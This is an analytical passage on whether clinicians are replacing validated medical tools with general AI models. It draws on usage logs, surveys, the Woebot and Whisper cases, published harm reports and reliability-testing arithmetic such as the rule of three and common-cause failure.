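Surveys of engineers don't show how often they ask a chatbot instead of running a solver. Medicine has better records, including the logs of one very widely used product. But rising AI use alone doesn't show that AI has displaced older tools. Doctors may have stopped using an older tool, which removes whatever assurance it gave. They may be using a general model alongside the older tool, which keeps that assurance and may add a second opinion. Or they may be asking questions they previously had no tool to answer, in which case the fair comparison is with having no tool.

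To document replacement, a researcher would need evidence that people who adopted a general model then used the specialized system less. Usage logs from both tools would show this, as would cancelled licences, but most published evidence covers only the general model.

### The growth of OpenEvidence

On 15 October 2026, *JAMA* published the first large-scale study of how clinicians use AI in patient care. Patel, Finlayson and colleagues analysed about 271 million questions that 952,008 US clinicians asked OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that period. Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026) reports that use per person also grew, from 18 questions a month to almost 40. About 90% of users came back from one month to the next, so most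 were not just trying it out.

The researchers used a language model to classify 38.8 million of the questions. Of the physicians' questions, 33.1% concerned treatment and management, 14.1% drug information and only 13.9% diagnosis. Jeannot (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, points out that most published evaluations test diagnosis or exam questions, so they provide little evidence about the most common use. NOHARM is an exception because it scores treatment plans.

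Clinicians often asked about subjects outside their specialty. Such questions made up 35% of the total in some specialties and 88% in emergency medicine, which had the highest share. That is partly to be expected, since emergency doctors treat everything from heart attacks to broken wrists. Even so, a cardiologist who asks about a skin drug is less able to spot a wrong answer than a dermatologist. Early-career doctors were also heavy users. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that physicians within ten years of graduation used the product about two and a half times as much as their share of the workforce would predict (a use ratio of 2.54).

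All this growth went to a specialist product, which counts against the simple view that general models displace specialist tools. ChatGPT was already popular when the study period began, and general models improved greatly during it, yet hundreds of thousands of clinicians took up OpenEvidence. The economic argument for displacement is also weaker here, because OpenEvidence matches general models on price. Verified clinicians use it for free, and Stenlund (2026), in *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*, reports that the company expects $400–500 million from advertising in 2026.

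However, OpenEvidence is not a validated tool, so its growth does not show that doctors are staying with validated ones. It may be displacing curated databases such as UpToDate. Patel and colleagues suggest that AI could supplement or replace traditional reference works and literature searches, but their logs cover only OpenEvidence. The logs don't show whether its users opened UpToDate less often or also used ChatGPT.

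Three of the researchers work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses its journals' content to the company. These interests matter less because the study counts users and does not judge the product's quality. It has no data on whether the answers were correct or what happened to patients. Other researchers have tested the product's answers, with conflicting results, but a systematic review, *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, found only 11 studies of the product. The review concluded that the product often reinforced clinical decisions instead of changing them, which suggests that many doctors use it to check a plan they already have.

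### General chatbots in hospitals and clinics

Surveys disagree about whether doctors prefer specialist products or general chatbots. In August and September 2025, Bagla, Hanna and colleagues surveyed all 70 clinicians who cared for general inpatients at a large teaching hospital in Atlanta, which had not endorsed any AI tool (*Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*). Of the 54 who replied, 36 used AI in their clinical work, and 30 of those named a medical product as their platform. General chatbots ranked ahead of medical products in a March 2026 survey of 1,165 physicians in seven countries, described in EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes*.

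| Tool | Atlanta hospital, 2025 | Seven countries, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 52% | 36% |
| ChatGPT | 7% | 83% |
| Gemini | 2% | 50% |
| UpToDate's AI search | Not reported | 32% |

Much of the difference probably comes from survey design. The Atlanta clinicians could name only one platform, so someone who used OpenEvidence every day and ChatGPT every week counted only as an OpenEvidence user. The seven-country percentages add up to 201%, so respondents named about two of these tools on average. This is some of the best evidence for added use, but it does not show whether doctors ask both tools the same question or use them for different jobs. The 83% may also include versions of ChatGPT made for clinicians.

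Geography also matters, because OpenEvidence is a product for US clinicians and withdrew from the European Union in spring 2026, while four of the seven countries are in Europe. European doctors who lost access could provide a natural test of displacement if someone recorded what they used next.

A third source is the part of the randomized study by Wu and colleagues in which physicians could use any resource they liked. OpenEvidence (2026) announced that these physicians chose its product more often than all other AI chatbots combined. This is weak evidence about doctors in general, because the comparison comes from about 200 written plans and many participants had responded to advertisements on social media or academic mailing lists. But the study recorded choices made during a task, which are often more trustworthy than what people remember in a survey.

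Headline figures for AI use can also mislead because they combine many activities. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reports that 81% of US physicians use AI or are aware of it in their practice. That total includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The other 72% used AI for at least one purpose, which could be billing codes or translation. The share using AI to summarize research and standards of care rose from 13% in 2024 to 39%, while the share using it for assistive diagnosis rose only from 12% to 17%. The survey had no question about whether these tools were general or specialist.

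In another survey, by the physician network Doximity, the share of respondents using AI rose from 47% in April 2025 to 63% in January 2026, according to TechTarget's *Survey*. Doximity sells a clinical AI tool and surveyed its own members. EMARKETER's *Frequency of AI Use in Clinical Practice Among US Physicians* (2026) cautions that the respondents may not represent physicians generally.

Official records are likely to miss staff who use AI without permission. Wolters Kluwer (2026), the publisher of UpToDate, announced a survey of 518 health-care workers in which 17% admitted using an unauthorized AI tool and another 40% had come across one without using it. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* reports that half of the respondents gave faster work as the reason for such use. People may hide a breach of policy even in an anonymous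 survey, so 17% could be too low. But the sponsor profits if hospitals worry about unauthorized tools, and the sample included administrators who never treat patients.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Shadow AI goes ‘mainstream’ in healthcare* describes a Black Book Market Research survey in which 58% of front-line staff had used ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or a similar tool for work in the previous month. Only 136 front-line staff took part, so even with perfect random sampling the true figure could be eight points higher or lower. Common uses included writing patient letters, emails and educational material, and synthesizing clinical information. Using ChatGPT to draft a letter does not replace a safety-critical tool, although a wrong dose in the letter could still hurt the patient.

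Hospitals could use their own records to measure replacement much more directly than any of these surveys. A hospital that runs a private chatbot for its clinicians, as NYU Langone does, could check whether they searched UpToDate less after they began using the chatbot. It could also separate requests for a dose from requests for a letter. These records would miss anything that staff typed into their own phones.

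### Woebot: a specialist tool that closed

Woebot is a rare case of a specialist tool that had trial evidence and disappeared as general models spread. Alison Darcy, a research psychologist, launched it in 2017 as a chatbot that taught cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that helps people notice and change unhelpful thoughts. It classified what the user typed and chose a reply that the company's writers had prepared. Woebot could respond clumsily to an unexpected message, but staff could check every reply before any user received it.

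Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) reported the first randomized trial in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*. They assigned 70 people aged 18 to 28 to two weeks with either Woebot or an e-book about depression. Symptoms of depression fell only in the Woebot group, and the groups differed by 0.44 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. The trial was short, 12 participants did not complete it, the e-book was a weak comparison, and Darcy had founded Woebot's maker. In 2021, the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to a Woebot product for postpartum depression. This status gives a maker closer contact with reviewers but does not authorize it to sell the product.

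The company shut down the app on 30 June 2025, after about 1.5 million people had used it. Darcy told the health news outlet STAT that the main reason was that meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorization was costly and difficult. Darcy added that large language models had made this harder, because AI was moving faster than the agency could work out how to regulate it.

This explanation concerns regulation and money rather than users leaving for ChatGPT. General models may still have contributed by making scripted replies seem dated. Woebot's makers could not simply add a language model while seeking authorization, whereas OpenAI could release a new version of ChatGPT without claiming that it treated any condition.

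There seems to be no public record of what Woebot's users did after it closed, but many people were already asking general chatbots for this kind of help. In a survey from early 2025, McBain and colleagues found that 13.1% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used generative AI for mental health advice. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week, nearly as many as used Woebot in its eight years. Most of them cannot have switched from Woebot. Some may have had nobody else to talk to, and others might otherwise have called a crisis line, which a count of app users would not show.

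A chatbot that generates its replies may provide therapy at least as well as a scripted one. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a generative chatbot, in a randomized trial of 210 adults, and symptoms improved more in those who used it than in those on a waiting list. But the researchers had trained Therabot for therapy and staff monitored its messages, so the result is not evidence that a general chatbot would help someone who uses it without monitoring.

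### Whisper: a general tool inside a medical product

General models can also enter medicine without any doctor choosing them. OpenAI released Whisper, a general speech recognizer, in 2022 and let anyone build it into software. The company Nabla used it in a product that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients and drafts the clinical note. In October 2024, the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using Nabla's product, which had transcribed an estimated seven million visits.

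OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in high-risk settings, and researchers had already found that it sometimes invented text. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran it on 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. The researchers judged that 38% of these inventions could cause harm, for example by adding violence or making false claims about a person. Invented text was more common in recordings with long silences, and people with aphasia tend to pause more.

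A rate of 1% per recording can be much higher per visit. Suppose a 15-minute appointment consists of 90 ten-second segments and each has an independent 1% chance of containing an invention. The chance of at least one in the appointment is

1 − 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 60%

This calculation is not an estimate for Nabla's product, because the company had adapted Whisper to medical speech, a complete note leaves out much of the conversation, and a doctor may catch the error. But it shows why a buyer should ask for the rate per visit. Medical appointments also contain long silences, such as when the doctor listens to the patient's chest.

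Invented text in a transcript can look plausible. The Associated Press described one transcript that contained the term "hyperactivated antibiotics", which do not exist. A doctor would probably notice that, but an ordinary drug that the patient never took would be harder to spot. Nabla told the reporters that its product erased the audio for data safety, so a doctor who later doubted a transcript could not check it against the recording.

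Whisper had improved by December 2023, when Koenecke and colleagues reran the problem recordings and found that most of the invented text had disappeared. OpenAI said it was working to reduce it further, and in March 2025 it released newer speech models that it described as more accurate. Nabla said it knew of the problem and was addressing it. A hospital would still need to know which version its supplier uses and how often the finished product invents text, and it can't learn either from OpenAI's tests of its own models.

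Whisper's spread is not clear evidence of displacement either, because the Associated Press did not report what the clinicians had used before. Some probably gave up specialist dictation software or a human scribe, while others had been typing their notes after the patient left. For the second group, the right comparison is between Whisper's errors and the errors and omissions in notes that tired doctors type themselves.

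### How much of this is replacement?

None of these records shows clinicians replacing a validated tool with a general model on a large scale. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because few of the studies could have detected it. For example, if a clinic let its IDx-DR contract lapse and started uploading photographs to a chatbot, the switch would not appear in OpenEvidence's logs, and a survey would count the clinic only as another AI user.

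The evidence for added use is stronger, because doctors name several tools and often use them to confirm a decision. New use may be the largest category, mainly because of patients. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* reports that clinicians tend to use health-care products while patients use general ones such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Just over half of the patients surveyed used AI to research side effects or learn more about a diagnosis, and 44% used it to learn about their symptoms. Most of them never had a validated tool for this, only search engines, leaflets and a doctor who might be hard to reach.

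Introducing a general model can reduce medical errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool built on GPT-4o that reviewed their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. They made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI helped run the study. The clinics had also put considerable work into fitting the tool into their routine, so a doctor who simply opens ChatGPT might not get the same benefit.

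Users can also move between categories over time. A doctor who adds ChatGPT to UpToDate this year may let the UpToDate subscription lapse next year, after the two have agreed many times. Each step would seem reasonable, and a survey would count the doctor as an AI user both times.

### Published cases of harm

Case reports give the most detailed accounts of harm after chatbot advice. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him. He had wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide bought online. He used it for three months and developed bromide poisoning, which can cause paranoia and hallucinations. He spent three weeks in hospital.

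The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. The response included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so the answer may have been correct for a question the man did not mean to ask. There would have been no reason for a diet-planning tool to suggest bromide.

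A second report, *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024), describes a man who developed double vision after a procedure for an irregular heartbeat. He relied on ChatGPT's assessment of his symptoms and put off seeking care. Doctors later diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain that often precedes a stroke. The case resembles the triage experiments, where chatbots did well on textbook emergencies but worse when the patient still seemed fairly healthy.

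Neither man had given up a validated tool. Each might otherwise have asked a doctor, searched the internet or acted on his own idea, and a case report cannot show what would have happened. Families have also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to suicides. Lawsuits can reveal complete conversations, which doctors rarely see, but the claims remain allegations until a court has tested them.

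ECRI, an American non-profit that investigates the safety of medical technology, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. It noted that general chatbots are neither regulated as medical devices nor validated for health care, although clinicians, patients and hospital staff increasingly use them. In one test, ECRI asked a chatbot whether staff could place the return electrode for electrosurgery over a patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot approved the placement, which would have put the patient at risk of burns.

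ECRI's experts base the ranking on their judgement of how severe, widespread and preventable each hazard is and which ones most need attention, so first place does not mean that chatbots injured more patients than any other technology. AI also topped ECRI's 2025 list, but that entry covered AI-enabled health technologies in general, including specialist products.

### Why incident reports do not give a rate

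A single well-documented case can show that a type of failure is possible. After the bromide report, developers know that a chatbot may suggest a chemical substitute to someone who intends to eat it, and they can test for that. But the case doesn't show how many people asked similar questions and came to no harm. Medical journals also seldom report cases in which a chatbot correctly sent someone to hospital.

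The number of reports depends on much more than how dangerous a tool is. If people use a tool *N* times, each use has a chance *h* of causing serious harm, someone connects the harm to the tool with probability *d*, and that person reports it with probability *r*, the expected number of reports is

R = N × h × d × r

Suppose a general model answers 40 million medical questions and four reports of serious harm appear. The model could have harmed 40 people, or one per million questions, with one case in ten reported. It could also have harmed 400 people, or one per 100,000 questions, with one case in a hundred reported. An investigator who has only the four reports cannot tell which is true.

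For general chatbots, *d* is probably low. In the American Medical Association survey, 30% of physicians thought most of their patients were using AI, but only 8% said most of their patients told them so, and 29% had never had a patient mention it. A doctor treating a stroke patient who arrived late may not ask whether the patient consulted a chatbot the day before. Omissions are even harder to trace, because if a doctor leaves out a test because an AI-generated plan did not include it, the medical record shows only that nobody ordered the test.

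Reporting also differs by type of product. In the United States, makers of medical devices must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries their products may have caused, and about some malfunctions. Hospitals must also report such deaths and injuries, and doctors and patients may do so voluntarily. This is how the FDA learned of the 13 deaths linked to glucose strips. The maker of a general model declares no medical use, so the model usually does not count as a medical device and these reporting duties do not apply. A nurse could still send the FDA a voluntary report about ChatGPT, but would have to think of doing so.

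Counting reports could therefore make a validated tool look more dangerous than a general model. Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *More than algorithms*, found 266 safety events involving machine-learning devices in FDA reports from 2015 to 2021. Most concerned faults in the device or its data. Mistakes in how people used the devices made up 7% of the events but were about four times as likely to involve harm. Users of a general model have far more freedom to choose the task and the wording, and no comparable set of reports exists for studying their mistakes.

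Public collections such as the AI Incident Database cover general models, but they depend heavily on news stories. Journalists are more likely to write about a strange poisoning than about a slightly wrong dose of a common drug, even if the dose error is far more common. The number of entries also rises when more people use AI or more reporters cover it, so a year-on-year increase does not show that the models have become less safe.

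To estimate the rate of harm, researchers have to start with a set of uses and track the outcomes, as Korom and colleagues did with patient visits. OpenEvidence's logs of millions of treatment questions could provide the uses, and a hospital could provide the outcomes by linking those logs to patient records. To learn whether the switch had made its patients safer, the hospital would also need logs from its general chatbot and from UpToDate.

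## How much evidence a replacement needs, and what is lost with the old tool

Records of harm from a general model become available only after people have switched to it. A hospital can test the model beforehand, but when failures are rare, a test with no failures is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### What a clean test shows

When some surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that the true rate could still be well above zero. They recommended a calculation often called the rule of three.

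Suppose a tool fails in a fraction *p* of cases. The chance that *n* cases in a row all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A hospital that tests a model on 100 cases and sees no failures cannot rule out a failure rate of 3%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. If one case fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of cases, and the hospital would need about 47,000 cases.

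The bound is not an estimate of the failure rate, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that it can mislead people who use it to compare treatments. A chatbot with no failures in 300 cases has a bound of 1% and one with no failures in 3,000 has a bound of 0.1%, but the difference may only reflect how many cases each was tested on.

The cases also have to be independent. Ramaswamy and colleagues collected 128 responses from ChatGPT Health to textbook emergencies and found no under-triage errors. If the responses were independent, the upper bound on the error rate would be 2.3%. But they covered only eight case descriptions, each in 16 versions. If ChatGPT Health tends to get all versions of a description right or all of them wrong, the test is closer to eight cases, and the bound is about 31%.

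The same arithmetic applies to validated tools. IDx-DR missed one of 38 patients with sight-threatening disease, so its true miss rate for such patients could be as high as 12%. A clinic can at least do this calculation before buying IDx-DR, because its investigators published the counts.

### Comparing two tools

A hospital that already has a specialist tool needs to know whether the general model misses more. Suppose the old tool misses 2% of cases and the new one misses 3%. If each tool gets its own group of patients, or arm, the number of cases needed in each arm is

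*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false finding to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With miss rates of 2% and 3%, the result is

*n* = 7.84 × 0.0487 / 0.0001 ≈ 3,800

A tool can miss a disease only in someone who has it, and 198 of 819 patients in the IDx-DR trial had more than mild retinopathy. At that rate, a trial comparing how often tools miss the disease would need almost 16,000 patients in each arm, whereas the whole IDx-DR trial enrolled 900.

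Hospitals can reduce this number by testing both tools on the same images. If the new tool misses everything the old one misses and a few more, about 800 images of diseased eyes are enough. If the two tools' errors are unrelated, the hospital still needs about 3,800.

A trial with 500 cases per arm would detect the difference between error rates of 2% and 3% only about one time in six, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence that the tools are equally safe. Rarer errors require larger trials. Telling 0.2% from 0.3% takes about 39,000 cases per arm.

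### The limits of reliability testing

Software engineers met this problem decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that software met the aircraft target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They assumed an observer with no prior opinion about a program, who watches it run for *t*₀ hours without failure. For that observer, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failure is

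*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

An observer who has watched a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give even odds that it will run another 1,000 without one. To give even odds on a billion hours, the observer would first have to watch a billion failure-free hours, which would take about 114,000 years.

Testing many copies of a system at once can still take too long to be practical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years.

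Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the wait, because the faults that appear often get fixed first and the rare ones remain. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

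Most medical and engineering questions don't need aircraft-level reliability, and testers can ask them quickly. Butler and Finelli made an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. A hospital could put 30,000 dosing questions to a general model in a day, but checking the answers at five minutes each would take a pharmacist 2,500 hours.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a retrospective after 20 years, reports that cheap computing had let testers run far more cases, so the limit on testing depended more on whether they could trust the answer key. Suppose the pharmacists' key is wrong 1% of the time. Across 30,000 questions, the key would contain about 300 errors, while a model that fails once in 10,000 questions would make about three, so nearly all the mismatches between the two would be the pharmacists' mistakes.

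Littlewood and Strigini also objected to being cited as if they had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can prove. They had argued that the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. That leaves room for strong claims about simple software, but less for strong claims about general models.

### Why general models are harder to test

The rule of three assumes that the test cases resemble the cases the tool will be used on, but a general model has no declared intended use to define those cases. Littlewood and Strigini note that a program may be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that there is no accepted way to convert one user's result into the other's.

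Even a large random sample gives little evidence about small groups. In the invented pharmacy, 4% of the questions concerned patients with kidney failure. If the tool answered 30,000 questions without an error, about 1,200 of them would concern those patients, so the upper bound on the error rate for that group would be 0.25%, which is 25 times the overall bound. A drug combination that comes up once in 1,000 questions would appear about 30 times, and the bound for it would be about 10%.

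The model's answers can also vary with the wording of the question. Suppose a doctor might ask about the same dose in 12 ways and the model answers 11 of them correctly. A tester who tries only one wording will usually miss the failure.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, measured how unevenly failures can be spread. They produced about 100,000 variants of each school mathematics problem they used by changing the names and numbers. One small model, gpt-oss-20b, had trouble with a problem about juggling balls, and about 82% of its failures involved a single value, the fraction 2/7. The failures persisted when Kim and colleagues ran the model many times and took the most common answer.

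This clustering can reduce the number of test runs needed. With random sampling, measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes around ten million runs. Kim and colleagues instead used a random sample to find some failures, then sampled more heavily from similar inputs. They weighted the results to correct for this, so a failure on an input tested 100 times as often as normal would count as a hundredth of a failure. In the best case, this cut the number of runs by a factor of 156.

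The method also found differences between models that would look equal on ordinary tests. On one problem, two models were both more than 99.9% accurate, but one failed 2.4 times as often as the other. These were small models doing simple arithmetic, and the method requires a list of everything that can vary in the question. Testers could write such a list for a dose calculator, but not for a chat window where a doctor can type anything.

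A new version of a model also needs new evidence, because an attempt to fix a program can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how serious that fault might be, and that only a long period of running without failure can restore confidence. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested how well successive versions of GPT and Claude judged the quality of engineering requirements. The median accuracy of the Claude models rose from 65% for Opus 4.1 to 74% for Opus 4.7, but several newer GPT models varied more from run to run than earlier ones in how often they raised false alarms.

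A hospital that spends 2,500 hours marking a model's answers may finish after the maker has replaced the model. It can avoid repeating some of that work by reusing the questions and asking pharmacists to mark only the answers that change with the new version. This works best for short answers such as a dose, because two versions will seldom word a paragraph identically, and most longer answers would need marking again.

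### Whether reliability improves as fast as accuracy

Research from 2026 is mixed, but most of it suggests that reliability rises more slowly than accuracy, so gains in accuracy may not much reduce the need for testing.

Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability lagged behind accuracy and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more in which one they try. On general assistant tasks, some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones at giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which follows the same measures, reports that all the models are much more likely to solve a task at least once in several runs than every time.

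Small error rates matter more in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step job without error only 37% of the time, if it never corrects itself. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that larger models were more reliable per step but none was perfect. In long tasks, accuracy per step also fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and agents rarely recovered from a mistake. This is a greater concern for work such as a hazard analysis of a whole chemical plant than for a dosing question, which involves few steps.

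*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports that larger models made fewer false statements at the start of a long answer, but their error rate rose more steeply towards the end. The paper measures this rise relative to the starting error rate, which can make a good model look bad. A model whose error rate goes from 1% to 4% has a fourfold rise and one that goes from 10% to 20% only a twofold rise, but the first makes fewer errors throughout. The result is a good reason to check the end of a long answer as carefully as the beginning, but not to prefer smaller models.

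*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, offers more encouraging evidence. The researchers gave models far more computation per task than most tests allow. Under these conditions, newer models usually solved harder tasks, and did so more reliably. In half of the main experiment's runs, however, the researchers told the model whether each answer was right and let it try again. An engineer with a verified solver can give a model similar feedback, but a doctor looking up an unfamiliar dose cannot.

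These studies suggest that reliability is improving, especially where something outside the model can check its answers, but a hospital still has to measure reliability separately from accuracy.

### When two checks fail together

Safety-critical workplaces rarely rely on one person or tool. If a doctor's prescription is wrong once in 100 times and the pharmacist misses one wrong prescription in 100, independent failures would let through only 1 in 10,000, by the same arithmetic as for the two reactor pumps. To allow for common-cause failures, engineers often assume that a share β of each check's failures affects both checks. If each check fails with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is approximately

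β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]²

With *p* = 1/100 and β = 10%, this is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 900. In a hospital with 100,000 prescriptions a year, the number of errors that get through rises from 10 to about 108.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both checks fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 900 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

Better checks don't remove the problem. Two checks that each fail once in 1,000 cases would both fail on the same case once in a million if their failures were independent, but about once in 10,000 if 10% of their failures were shared.

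Checks can fail together even if their designers never communicate. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program, all written to the same specification, on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 2% of cases are hard, and each of two checks fails on half of those and none of the rest. Each check fails in 1 in 100 cases overall, but both fail in a quarter of the hard cases, which is 1 in 200 of all cases.

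Suppose the hospital uses one general model throughout. The doctor asks it for a dose, the prescribing software uses it to look for mistakes, and the pharmacist consults it about anything unusual. The prescription appears to have passed three checks, but if the model has learned the wrong dose adjustment for kidney failure, it may give the same wrong answer each time. The old combination of a doctor's memory, a drug database and a pharmacist's training also had plenty of faults, but the three were less likely to share them.

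Running the model again is a weak substitute for a second check, because a majority vote did not remove the repeated failures Kim and colleagues found. A model from another company should be a better check, although it may have been trained on much of the same text, and many of the same cases will be hard for it. For example, the two fracture products tested on emergency X-rays came from different companies but often erred on the same images.

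A hospital is unlikely to discover the overlap by waiting for accidents. Butler and Finelli give an example in which two programs would fail together once in ten billion hours if their failures were independent, but actually do so once in ten million. Testing them for 100 years would probably not produce a single joint failure. The hospital will learn more by giving both checks deliberately difficult cases and counting how often they make the same mistake.

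### What disappears with the old tool

Staff can notice a general model's errors by comparing its results with a specialist tool's. A hospital can keep this benefit by running both tools on only a sample of patients. Suppose it has 100,000 scans a year that show a disease, and it also runs the old tool on 5% of them. If the old tool misses 2% and the new one 3%, they will disagree on at most 250 of those 5,000 scans. Specialists can review the disagreements in a few days, whereas marking all 5,000 would take weeks. They will still need to check some of the scans on which the tools agree, because both may have missed the disease.

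The tool's operating record also loses most of its value when the hospital retires it. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a tool that has run for ten years without a serious failure has a 91% chance of getting through the next year without one, compared with 8% for a replacement with one clean month. The 8% reflects how little an observer with no prior opinion knows about the replacement, which may be the better tool. Finding out will take some time, and if the model changes every few months, its record restarts each time.

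Specialist tools also need someone to maintain them. A drug database needs new drugs added, and IDx-DR, which was validated with one camera, would need validation with another if the manufacturer stopped making that camera. A vendor that loses most of its customers may stop maintaining its tool or close. A hospital that regrets switching may then be unable to return to the old tool. Hospitals that never switched can lose it too, because they depended on the same vendor.

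People can lose skill as well. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel. The researchers looked only at examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in about 28% of patients before the centres introduced the AI and in about 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

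The AI in the study was a specialist tool, so the study is no reason to prefer specialist tools to general models. It suggests that any convenient aid may weaken the skill it supports. A general model could have a wider effect because the same doctor may use it for diagnosis, doses and treatment plans. But when a hospital replaces one AI tool with another, its doctors may have little unaided skill left to lose.

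Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, argues that the larger risk is to whole professions. People need deep knowledge to check an AI's work, and they traditionally gained it by doing the junior tasks that AI now takes over. Lovett cites an experiment in which people performed better on a skill-building task with AI help but kept none of the advantage when they later worked alone. An employer that cuts junior jobs keeps all the savings, while every employer in the profession shares the later shortage of experts.

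Lovett presents this shortage as a prediction and expects it to vary by occupation, with less risk in nursing and the building trades, where people learn mainly through physical practice. If it occurs, it will also weaken the testing described above, because experts write the answer key and review disagreements.

### The case for narrow functions

Some researchers conclude that safety-critical work should stay with narrow systems, however capable general ones become. Their argument starts from the need to say what a system is supposed to do. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains that no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions, so a useful claim of dependability must state which properties and conditions it covers. The maker of a dose calculator can do this in a few pages, but the maker of a general model cannot.

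*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) defines a system as general if outside users can ask it to perform many tasks. A specialized system can therefore be very complex inside, as long as it offers few, well-defined services. Engineers can test such a component separately, sometimes prove that it is correct, and reuse it elsewhere. The paper's example is SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short digital fingerprint. It does only one thing, so experts have been able to study it for decades, and much modern software relies on it.

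A narrow component also needs fewer permissions. Software that reads retinal photographs has no reason to send email or change a prescription, so a hospital can block both actions and limit the damage if the software fails. Littlewood and Strigini similarly recommend putting the dangerous functions of critical software in separate, simple subsystems and looking specifically for their dangerous failures.

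El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that specification has limits. Nobody has written a complete specification for translation or for drafting an email, and people disagree about what some systems should do. A tool can also suit one setting so closely that it fails in any other. Stein's paradox offers a statistical argument for generality. When estimating three or more quantities, a method that pools all the data can have a lower expected total error than separate estimates, even if the quantities are unrelated. But the guarantee covers only the total, so the error for one quantity can increase, which matters if that quantity is the dose for patients with kidney failure.

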